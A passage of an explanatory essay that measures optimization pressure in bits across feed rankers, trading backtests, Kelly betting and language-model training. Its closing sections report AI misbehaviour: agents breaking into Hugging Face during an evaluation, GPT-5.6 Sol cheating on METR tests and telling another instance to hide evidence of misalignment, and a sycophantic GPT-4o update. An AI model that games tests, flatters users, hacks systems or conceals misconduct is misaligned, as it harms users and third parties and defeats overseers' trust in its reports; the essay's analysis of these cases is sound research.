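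Even if the estimate is much too high, the ranker's optimization pressure can't be the whole explanation. A follow-up report that December described a Meta team set up to fight fraud by advertisers in China. In the second half of 2024, banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the ranker weakened and then strengthened over that year. The changes in enforcement are a much more likely cause, and a count of bits doesn't include them.

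### Evidence from a feed

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter users said they wanted with what the ranker for the site's main feed gave them. Neither the scam figures nor the delivery audits include this comparison. Like an ad ranker, the feed chose items by predicting how people would respond, but it had no bids or conversions, and the researchers excluded ads.

The study used 806 people. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. The most recent tweets served as a baseline that users could choose for themselves, since Twitter let them switch to the chronological feed.

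Tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers wanted to see the ranked tweets only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, and wanted to see the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the same ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so for political tweets the proxy rose while users' stated preference fell.

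KL divergence can measure the shifts in anger and in stated preferences on one scale. If the ratings are roughly normal, a shift of $d$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $d^2/2$ nats. The minimum is 0.16 bits for anger and 0.0026 bits for stated preferences, about 60 times less. The ranking shifted anger much more than users' satisfaction, although nobody had set anger as a goal.

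Stated preferences are an imperfect target too. When the researchers reordered the same tweets by what each person said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan. But this was almost entirely because the reordering removed tweets from the person's political opponents and hostility towards the person's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the researchers measured reactions to individual tweets, which may not last. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about their political opponents. Neither those experiments nor the Twitter study could detect changes in what people choose to post. If writers learn that angry tweets reach more people, the chronological feed becomes angrier too, and the difference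 between the two feeds understates the ranking's effect.

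## How much optimization does a trading system apply?

Researchers choose a trading strategy by comparing candidates on past prices, and the strategy then chooses trades as new prices arrive. Researchers can compare millions of candidates, but much of their selection may be based on noise in the past prices. The system makes or loses money through its trades, but even an excellent strategy predicts the next price only slightly better than chance.

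### Ten bits of selection on noise

Researchers usually summarize a backtest by its annual Sharpe ratio. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2013) defines the ratio as the average excess return over a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns and multiplied by the square root of the number of returns per year. With 252 trading days in a year, a strategy whose average daily excess return is 0.05 standard deviations has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.79.

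Luck alone can produce a high Sharpe ratio. The measured annual ratio of a strategy without skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{y}$, where $y$ is the number of years of data, or 0.45 for five years. The best of 1,000 normally distributed draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 independent strategies without skill should show a ratio of about 3.24/√5, or 1.45, over five years. Choosing that strategy applies about 10 bits of selection, but the differences between the strategies are all noise, so the winner's expected Sharpe ratio on new data is zero.

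Someone who saw only the winner would be impressed, because a single strategy without skill has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of doing this well. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of strategies. Its last column shows how much data it takes for the average winner's ratio to fall to 1.

| Strategies tried | Log₂ of the number tried | Best Sharpe ratio on five years of data | Years of data for a best ratio of 1 |
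|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| 45 | 5.5 | 0.99 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.45 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 2.17 | 23.7 |

A researcher can easily try this many strategies without noticing, since a strategy with seven on/off settings already has 128 versions. Bailey and colleagues also generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best of 8,800 monthly trading rules, which differed in the day they entered, how long they held, when they cut losses and whether they bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that its true ratio was below zero.

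Picking one of 8,800 combinations is nominally 13 bits of selection, but many of the combinations must have been near-duplicates, since buying on the same day and holding for four days or five makes much the same trades. On that much data, the best of 8,800 independent strategies would have an average ratio of about 1.9, and the observed 1.27 is roughly what the best of 100 would have. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) found the same problem in searches run by language models, where 100 candidate strategies amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones. Choosing among those 100 is nominally 6.6 bits of selection, but it counts as at most 3 bits when estimating how good a result luck alone could produce.

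Selecting on a backtest improves expected performance if the candidates differ in skill. Suppose their true Sharpe ratios average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of 1,000 candidates on five years of data should then have a backtested ratio of about 1.59 and an expected true ratio of 0.26. The ten bits of selection produce a real improvement, but five sixths of the backtested ratio is luck. This is regressional Goodhart with a very noisy proxy.

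Overfitting can also cause losses. If past returns don't predict future ones, an overfitted strategy should lose only its trading costs on new data. Bailey and colleagues show that it does worse when gains tend to reverse. In their simplest case, every version of a strategy has the same average return over the whole period and the same volatility in each half, so the version that does best in the first half must do worst in the second. Their conclusion that a good backtest is a sign of future losses when advisers don't control for overfitting is too strong as a general rule, because many published strategies have stayed profitable on later data.

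### Correcting for the search

The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects a backtest for the number of strategies tried and for returns that are not normally distributed. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed it because analysts can now backtest millions of alternatives. The correction begins by estimating the ratio that the luckiest of $N$ strategies without skill would reach:

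$$SR_0 = m_N\sqrt{V}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried, and $m_N$ is the expected highest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is 3.24 when $N$ is 1,000. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of exactly $SR_0$ would score lower than the winner did.

In the example with 1,000 strategies, $SR_0$ is about 1.45, so if the best strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1.45, its deflated Sharpe ratio is only 50%. It would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 to reach 95%. A strategy chosen in advance, with no others tested, would need only 0.74.

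*The probability of backtest overfitting*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, proposed a related check that uses ranks to estimate how often the strategy chosen by a search will do poorly on other data. In the version used in *What survives honest evaluation*, the researcher cuts the past data into 16 blocks, picks the best strategy on eight of them and looks up its rank on the other eight, then repeats this for every way of dividing the blocks. If the strategies differ only by luck, the chosen one should rank below the median about half the time.

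The correction depends on an honest value of $N$, which Bailey and colleagues say researchers almost never report. It also assumes that the backtest is sound. *What survives honest evaluation* includes a deliberately flawed strategy that uses future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both tests, because its score did not come from luck. Counting how much selection took place can't detect other flaws in the proxy.

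### How strategies perform on new data

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested 97 stock characteristics that academic studies had linked to later returns. For each characteristic, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks the original study favoured and bet against the fifth at the other end. These portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month over the periods the original studies covered. Their returns were 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

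The 26% is an upper limit on the share due to luck and other statistical bias, because some investors probably traded on the findings before publication. That is surprisingly low compared with the example of the best of 1,000, perhaps partly because the original data covered 27 years on average. Over that long a period, the best of 1,000 strategies without skill would reach only about 0.62.

Commercial strategies have done worse. In a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted, performance deteriorated by a median of 73% between the backtest and live use, according to the abstract reproduced by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2018).

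*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 trading strategies that users had built and backtested on the online platform Quantopian, each with at least six months of later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, which implies a correlation below 0.16. A strategy three standard deviations above average in its backtest should therefore, on average, be less than half a standard deviation above average later. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later results fell short of its backtest. This directly supports the selection argument because it links the shortfall to the amount of searching. However, six months is a short test, and noise in the later returns also lowers the correlation.

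Strategies that use language models have been open to the same criticism. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, note that several developers tested their systems on fewer than ten stocks for less than a year. The researchers reran one system, FinMem, on four well-known stocks over the six months its developers had used. The developers' reported Sharpe ratios average 1.59 across the four stocks. The reruns average 0.59 with one language model and 0.28 with another. Holding the stocks gives 0.37, and ARIMA, a much older statistical forecasting method, gives 0.95.

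Those six months are too short to show much either way, because a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4. In the longer test, which covered two decades and more than 100 stocks, Li and colleagues found that the reported advantages shrank considerably. The systems were too cautious when markets rose and took too much risk when markets fell.

Language models can also search for strategies instead of making each trade. *What survives honest evaluation* tested searches of up to 100 candidates by two models, using 453 US stocks and a separate set of 39 funds. Every strategy the models found failed the paper's statistical checks, although passive investments in the market passed. Gençay then built a correction for repeated attempts into the search, so the score a candidate needed depended on how many candidates the model had already tried and how widely their scores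 varied. Of the 37 searches with this correction, 36 ended without an acceptable strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. In both groups, the chosen strategies' results on new data were statistically compatible with zero.

These tests can miss moderate skill. *What survives honest evaluation* used evaluation periods of four and nine years. For a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero, a strategy needs a measured Sharpe ratio of about 1 over four years, or about 0.65 over nine. The models' strategies may therefore have had a small real advantage that the tests could not distinguish from luck.

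### What a trading signal is worth

A running strategy's signal is useful only if it carries information about future prices that the market doesn't already reflect. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out how fast a gambler with such a signal can grow his capital. The gambler receives results over a private wire before other people know them, but the wire sometimes transmits the wrong result. The odds are fair, meaning they match the true probabilities for someone without the wire.

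Suppose each bet is at even money and the wire is right 60% of the time. Betting everything each time maximizes the gambler's expected capital, which would be 6.2 times the original after ten bets. But the gambler would have a 99.4% chance of being broke by then. Kelly instead maximized the long-run growth rate. If the gambler stakes a fraction $f$ of current capital, the rate in doublings per bet is

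$$G = 0.6\log_2(1+f) + 0.4\log_2(1-f)$$

This is highest when $f$ is 0.2, the difference between the chances of winning and losing. The growth rate is then

$$G_{\max} = 1 + 0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.029 \text{ bits}$$

A bet that wins 60% of the time therefore carries only 0.029 bits. Capital grows by about 2% per bet in the long run and doubles roughly every 34 bets.

Kelly proved that the same equality holds for any number of outcomes. With fair odds, the highest growth rate a signal allows equals its mutual information with the outcome, which is how much seeing the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome on average. The 0.029 bits are also the KL divergence of a 60–40 chance from a 50–50 chance. The odds set the baseline probabilities, and the gambler's wealth can grow faster the more the true probabilities, given the signal, differ from them.

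Strategies with normally distributed returns follow a similar rule. If a trader can borrow freely at the risk-free rate and trade without costs, the maximum growth above that rate is about $S^2/2$ nats a year, where $S$ is the true annual Sharpe ratio. A ratio of 1, which would be very good over a long period, gives 0.72 bits a year, or 0.003 bits per trading day. If the baseline makes buying, selling and holding equally likely, a timing strategy that chooses among them each day can apply up to 1.58 bits of selection per day, but hardly any of that is information about what the price will do.

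A gambler who overestimates a signal can lose money on it even if the signal is real. If the gambler believes the wire is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 60%, the formula recommends staking 40% of capital. The growth rate at that stake is −0.0035 bits per bet, so the gambler's capital slowly shrinks toward zero.

Selection on noise makes this mistake likely. A trader might believe the best backtest among 1,000 strategies without skill, and borrow the amount that would maximize growth if the true Sharpe ratio were 1.45. The true ratio is zero, so the trader's capital shrinks at a typical rate of 1.05 nats a year, a loss of about 65%. Staking half as much still loses 23% a year. Bailey and colleagues also warn that investors who trust an inflated backtest are likely to borrow too much.

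### How the market pushes back

A successful strategy tends to remove its own profit. Kelly describes how this happens at a racetrack where all the stakes go to the winners. If the odds on a horse are too generous, people bet on it and the odds fall. He thought the same thing probably happens in the stock market. McLean explained his results with Pontiff similarly to Fortune (2012), saying that investors read about a strategy and trade on it, which moves prices closer to what the shares are worth and makes the strategy less profitable.

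Growth falls faster than the mispricing. Suppose other people's bets move the odds in the 60% bet example from 50% to 55%, halfway to the true chance. The KL divergence between the true chance and the odds drops from 0.029 bits to 0.007, so halving the error removes three quarters of the growth. By the same rule, a 58% fall in a strategy's returns with no change in volatility removes 82% of the growth it could support.

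McLean and Pontiff found several signs that investors' trading caused part of the fall in returns after publication. Trading volume rose in the stocks concerned, and bets against the stocks that a study marked as overpriced increased relative to bets against the others. Returns fell more when the stocks were cheap to trade, as expected if investors were competing for the profit. The returns of a published strategy also began to move more closely with those of other published strategies, which overfitting alone would not explain.

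*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a summary of research from the investment firm CFM, reports that the fall in a new strategy's Sharpe ratio is five percentage points larger for each later year of publication. Either more competition or more overfitting could produce that trend. The other important predictors of the fall, such as the number of operations the strategy's formula required, were directly related to overfitting.

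Price impact limits a strategy even if nobody copies it. Buying pushes the price up before the buyer has finished, and a larger order pushes it further. *What survives honest evaluation* uses a common rule in which the cost per dollar traded grows with the square root of the order's size. If a strategy expects to earn $e$ per dollar before this cost, an order of size $Q$ earns

$$eQ - cQ^{3/2}$$

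where $c$ depends on how easily the market absorbs orders. Profit is highest when the cost per dollar is two thirds of $e$, so even the best order size gives up most of the strategy's advantage. An order 2.25 times as large earns nothing. More search may find a better signal, but the trader can't make the signal pay indefinitely more by trading on a larger scale.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

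On May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission attributed the fall to a large investor's use of an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

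High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began passing them among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same investor had earlier needed more than five hours for a sale of that size. Prices began to recover after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

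The selling algorithm did almost no optimization. It followed a fixed rule that used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and its own sales helped break the link between the two. This is an example of causal Goodhart with almost no selection. The traders on the other side were probably the product of a lot of optimization, but according to the official account, the crash resulted from how the programs interacted in an already unsettled market.

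Faulty software cost Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, more than $460 million in 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On August 1, 2012, an old function on that server began sending orders without tracking how many shares it had already bought or sold. The system made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. No part of the system was searching for a high score, so measuring optimization pressure would not have revealed the danger.

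### Traders that learn to collude

Trading programs that learn from their profits can also interact badly. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated such traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Each trader had private information about an asset's value and used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. The traders could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would. This kept prices from reflecting their information and earned them higher profits.

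The traders reached this result in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, a trader could infer from the price that someone had placed an unusually large order. The traders learned to respond with a period of aggressive trading that reduced everyone's profits, and the prospect of this kept their orders small. When there was a lot of random trading, they could no longer detect large orders from the price, and a flaw in the learning kept their orders small instead. An aggressive order sometimes lost money through bad luck, the algorithm lowered its estimate of how profitable such orders were, and the trader rarely tried one again. Because all the traders learned with the same bias, they all became cautious.

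Pursuing profit worked well for the traders here, but it made prices less informative, which hurts everyone who relies on them. Measuring each trader's optimization separately would not capture this harm, because it depends on what the other traders have learned. More optimization would not necessarily increase the harm. In a market with heavy random trading, a better learner would retry orders that had done badly by chance, find that they were profitable, and compete.

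## How much optimization does a language-model agent apply?

Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulated traders learned only from their profits. A language-model agent learns to imitate a vast amount of human text before it receives any rewards. Developers and users then apply several more rounds of selection, each starting from the result of the last.

### Layers of selection

Pretraining changes a model's behaviour by far the most. It cuts the uncertainty about each token from about 16 bits to about 3, so the model's KL divergence from random tokens is about 13 bits per token, or 13,000 bits for a 1,000-token answer. Most of this divergence comes from producing ordinary language, and pretraining optimizes for accuracy at predicting what people wrote. Researchers who want to measure how strongly a model optimizes for some other score therefore usually use the pretrained model as the baseline.

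OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next two stages of training for the models in ChatGPT. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result.

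Selection continues when someone uses the model. An agent can attempt a task several times and keep the best result, or several agents can work on it at once.

| Layer | Base policy | What the layer selects for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random tokens | Accurate prediction of human text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The pretrained model | Similarity to example answers |
| Reinforcement learning | The fine-tuned model, or the pretrained one if developers skip fine-tuning | Reward from preferences or automatic checks |
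| Repeated attempts and search | One attempt by the trained model | A good result according to a test or the model's own judgment |
| Many agents in parallel | One agent working alone | The best result, or a combination of results |

### Success one time in a hundred

Suppose a base model completes a task in 1% of its attempts, and training makes it succeed every time. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model must then be at least ln 100, which is 4.6 nats or 6.6 bits. A user who instead sampled repeatedly from the base model would need 100 attempts on average to get a success, and 160 attempts for an 80% chance of at least one.

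| Base model's success rate | Least KL for certain success, in nats | In bits | Attempts for an 80% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.3 | About 15 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 6.6 | About 160 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 13.3 | About 16,000 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 19.9 | About 1.6 million |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that these figures are minimums. If $p$ is the base model's success rate and $\pi$ is any policy that always succeeds, then

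$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \ln\frac{1}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\text{ given success})$$

The first term is the amount of optimization needed to avoid failure. The second measures how much the policy's successes differ from the base model's, and it is zero only if the policy produces them in the same proportions as the base model.

A pass-or-fail reward does not limit the second term. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers. The base model gives the three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, so it is right half of the time. A policy that gives only those three, in the same proportions, is 1 bit from the base model. A policy that always gives the first correct answer is 3.3 bits away, but both policies earn the maximum reward.

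Most training leaves a model well short of certain success. In one experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%. This gain alone requires an average KL divergence of at least 0.09 bits per problem. As with ads and clicks, the policy may have moved much further than this minimum.

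### Five hundred nats over a long task

The KL divergence between a trained model and its base model can be computed one token at a time, by comparing the probabilities the two models give to the next token. The total for a task is the sum of these divergences, averaged over what the trained model does. Text returned by a search engine or another tool adds nothing to the total, because the tool responds the same way to both models if they have taken the same actions so far.

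If an agent writes 50,000 tokens and its average divergence from the base model is 0.01 nats per token, the total is 500 nats, or 721 bits. The best-of-n formula converts this to about 10^218 attempts. Nobody could run the base model that many times to test whether its best attempt would match the trained agent.

The figure is also a poor measure of how well the agent does its task. If the base model succeeds 1% of the time and the trained agent always does, that improvement required only 4.6 of the 500 nats. The other 495 may come from changes in style, such as longer explanations, or from improvements that the test doesn't measure, such as faster work.

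Long tasks require more selection when each step can go wrong. An agent that must get 100 steps right, and gets each one right 95% of the time, completes about 0.6% of its attempts. Eliminating the errors takes at least 5.1 nats of selection. Spread over 50,000 tokens, that is about 0.0001 nats per token, a hundredth of the rate in the example.

### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

Most of the shift in a real model may occur at a small number of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. It measured the shift with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence but can't exceed 0.69 nats. On competition problems, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. If an average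 KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token came entirely from 2% of the tokens, the divergence at those tokens would average 0.5 nats. Turning an even choice between two words into a 95% preference for one produces about the same divergence.

These few tokens affect accuracy. When the researchers let the base model write most of an answer but inserted a small fraction of tokens chosen by the trained model, the gains in accuracy gradually returned. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level. This is evidence that, at least for mathematics, the shift is not entirely stylistic. However, the divergence was highest near the start of answers and rose again near the end, and the researchers link the later rise to how the model formats and finishes its answers.

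Reinforcement learning also moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a simulated robot task. They rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on a new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning were closer to their base models than the supervised ones were, and had lost less of their other abilities. Reinforcement learning reinforces answers the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would hardly ever have given. This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n.

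To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that trained on the model's own answers changed it less than the two that used answers from elsewhere, and penalizing wrong answers made little difference. In a small image-classification task, the researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the model closest to its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did.

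KL divergence on the new task predicted how much the models forgot. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image task and 71% in the language models. The best predictor averaged the log-ratio over the base model's outputs. Averaging over the trained model's outputs, which is the usual method, did nearly as well in the image task, at 93%. KL divergence may therefore be more useful for measuring side effects than for measuring how strongly a model pursues its reward. Changes unrelated to the reward make it a poor measure of optimization, but they are part of what a measure of side effects should count.

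KL divergence in the usual direction can be small even when a model loses a useful method. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 90% of the time and by another 10% of the time. Training that eliminates the second method produces a divergence of only 0.11 nats. If the second method is the only one that works on some other problem, and the model no longer tries it there either, the model can no longer solve that problem. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with the usual KL penalty, or with none, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Reversing the direction of the penalty, so that training penalizes a model for abandoning answers its base model gave, improved results with both one attempt and many.

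Theory gives some reason to expect such losses. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards ends at the successful policy closest to the base model. However, their proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of policies, and they acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form one. Dymetman argues that when a network can't reproduce the base model's successes in their original proportions, strong pressure for success tends to concentrate the network on a few correct answers.

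### Can training find what sampling would not?

If a base model could solve the same problems as its trained version given enough attempts, training has only made those successes more frequent. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

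The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In the experiment where accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell as training continued.

A model with many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the base model's correct answers. They checked 25 school-level mathematics problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer rested on valid reasoning. In another test, which used only two problems, the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers.

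These results allow a rough estimate of how much selection the training provided. Yue and colleagues trained models with six reinforcement-learning algorithms. With 256 attempts, the base model solved over 40 percentage points more problems than any of the trained models did with one. On these problems, training was therefore equivalent to picking the best of fewer than 256 base-model attempts, or less than 8 bits of selection. This comparison assumes that something can recognize a correct answer among the 256, which is easy for code with good tests but hard for an open-ended report.

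Agents that use tools may be different. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that some questions require a sequence of searches. For example, an agent must look up a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't find the answer this way, however many attempts it gets. A fair comparison must therefore give the base model as many rounds of tool use as the trained agent.

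Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, then gave the base model and each trained version 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions that required chained searches, the base model solved 77, the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a version fine-tuned on expert examples for the same training questions solved 73. On 100 mathematics problems, which the agents had not been trained for and attempted without tools, the reinforcement-learning version solved the same number as the base model.

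There is only weak evidence for Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on chained searches. Of the six chained questions that only one of the two models solved, the trained agent solved five and the base model solved one. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The split was also five to one on simpler questions that needed two independent searches, so the result doesn't show that chaining is what matters. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, since a model with a 1% success rate would do so 53% of the time. The evidence for an advantage over supervised fine-tuning is stronger, with nine chained questions solved only by the agent trained by reinforcement learning and one only by the fine-tuned version.

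Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time, it has about an 8% chance of producing any success to learn from. At a success rate of one in a million, the chance is less than one in 100,000. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of tokens a model may write with the average number it needs to reach its first correct solution. The paper proves that as this ratio approaches zero, the number of attempts required for training grows without limit. In its experiments, training worked best when the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.

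Training in stages can still teach a model to do things that would take too many attempts to find by sampling. Suppose a task has two parts, and the base model gets each right once in 1,000 attempts. It completes both about once in a million attempts, so success on the whole task represents about 20 bits of optimization. But if developers reward the first part separately, the model can learn it from a few thousand attempts, learn the second from a few thousand more, and then complete the whole task reliably.

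Yue and colleagues found that a small model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. They leave open whether much more reinforcement learning, or practice in environments that respond to the model's actions, would have the same effect. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the 8-bit figure is a poor guide to the largest agents of 2026.

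### Repeated attempts and parallel agents

Suppose training raises an agent's success rate on a task from 1% to 50%. If the agent then makes four attempts and a reliable test identifies any success, it succeeds 94% of the time. Training accounts for at least 2.3 bits of KL divergence from the base model, and using four attempts instead of one adds 0.7 bits relative to the trained model. But the whole system is at least 5.9 bits from the base model, about twice the sum of those two figures.

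Best-of-n equivalents are easier to combine because they multiply. The original model would need 69 attempts for a 50% chance of success, so four attempts by the trained agent are equivalent to 276 by the original model, or 8.1 bits. Measuring the agent only while it is in use would capture just the two bits that come from making four attempts.

The same rule applies to parallel agents that work separately. Running 1,000 copies and keeping the best result adds about 10 bits to whatever one copy achieves. However, agents that share a plan or exchange messages are not making independent attempts, because one agent's discovery changes what the others try. The formula then doesn't apply, and the natural baseline is the same number of agents without communication.

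Communication can also spread unwanted behaviour. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 a large group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity evaluation. A month earlier, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

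### An update that pleased its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

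The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't suggest that it trained the model harder than before. Changing what the training rewarded seems to have been enough to make the model more sycophantic, and measuring optimization in bits would not have revealed that change.

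OpenAI's checks before the release mostly missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and launched because users had responded well. The trial measured user approval, including thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to favour the same flattering answers that training had rewarded. Choosing between the old model and the new one was at most one bit of selection, though it determined which model hundreds of millions of people would use.

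### Eleven hours or 270

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. A time horizon measures capability and has no baseline, so it can't be converted into bits. But METR's results show how much a score can depend on whether it includes successes that the test's designers didn't intend.

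GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

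| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results, and leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

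Selection can produce cheating even if nobody intends it. Suppose a base model solves a hard task honestly once in 1,000 attempts and passes the test by cheating once in 100. Keeping only the attempts that pass applies 6.5 bits of selection, and 91% of the attempts kept are cheats. Honest solutions are 91 times as common among these attempts as they were before selection, but someone who trusts the test will still usually be wrong. If honest solutions become ten times rarer while cheating stays as common, 99% of the passes are cheats. METR doesn't say how GPT-5.6 Sol came to cheat, but this simple model suggests that a flawed test becomes less reliable as tasks get harder, even if the flaw stays the same.

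Developers can remove the cheating they detect, but the absence of detected cheating then becomes another proxy, since a model could meet it by hiding its cheating. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported the misbehaviour. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because that decision reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

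## Can the three sets of figures be compared?

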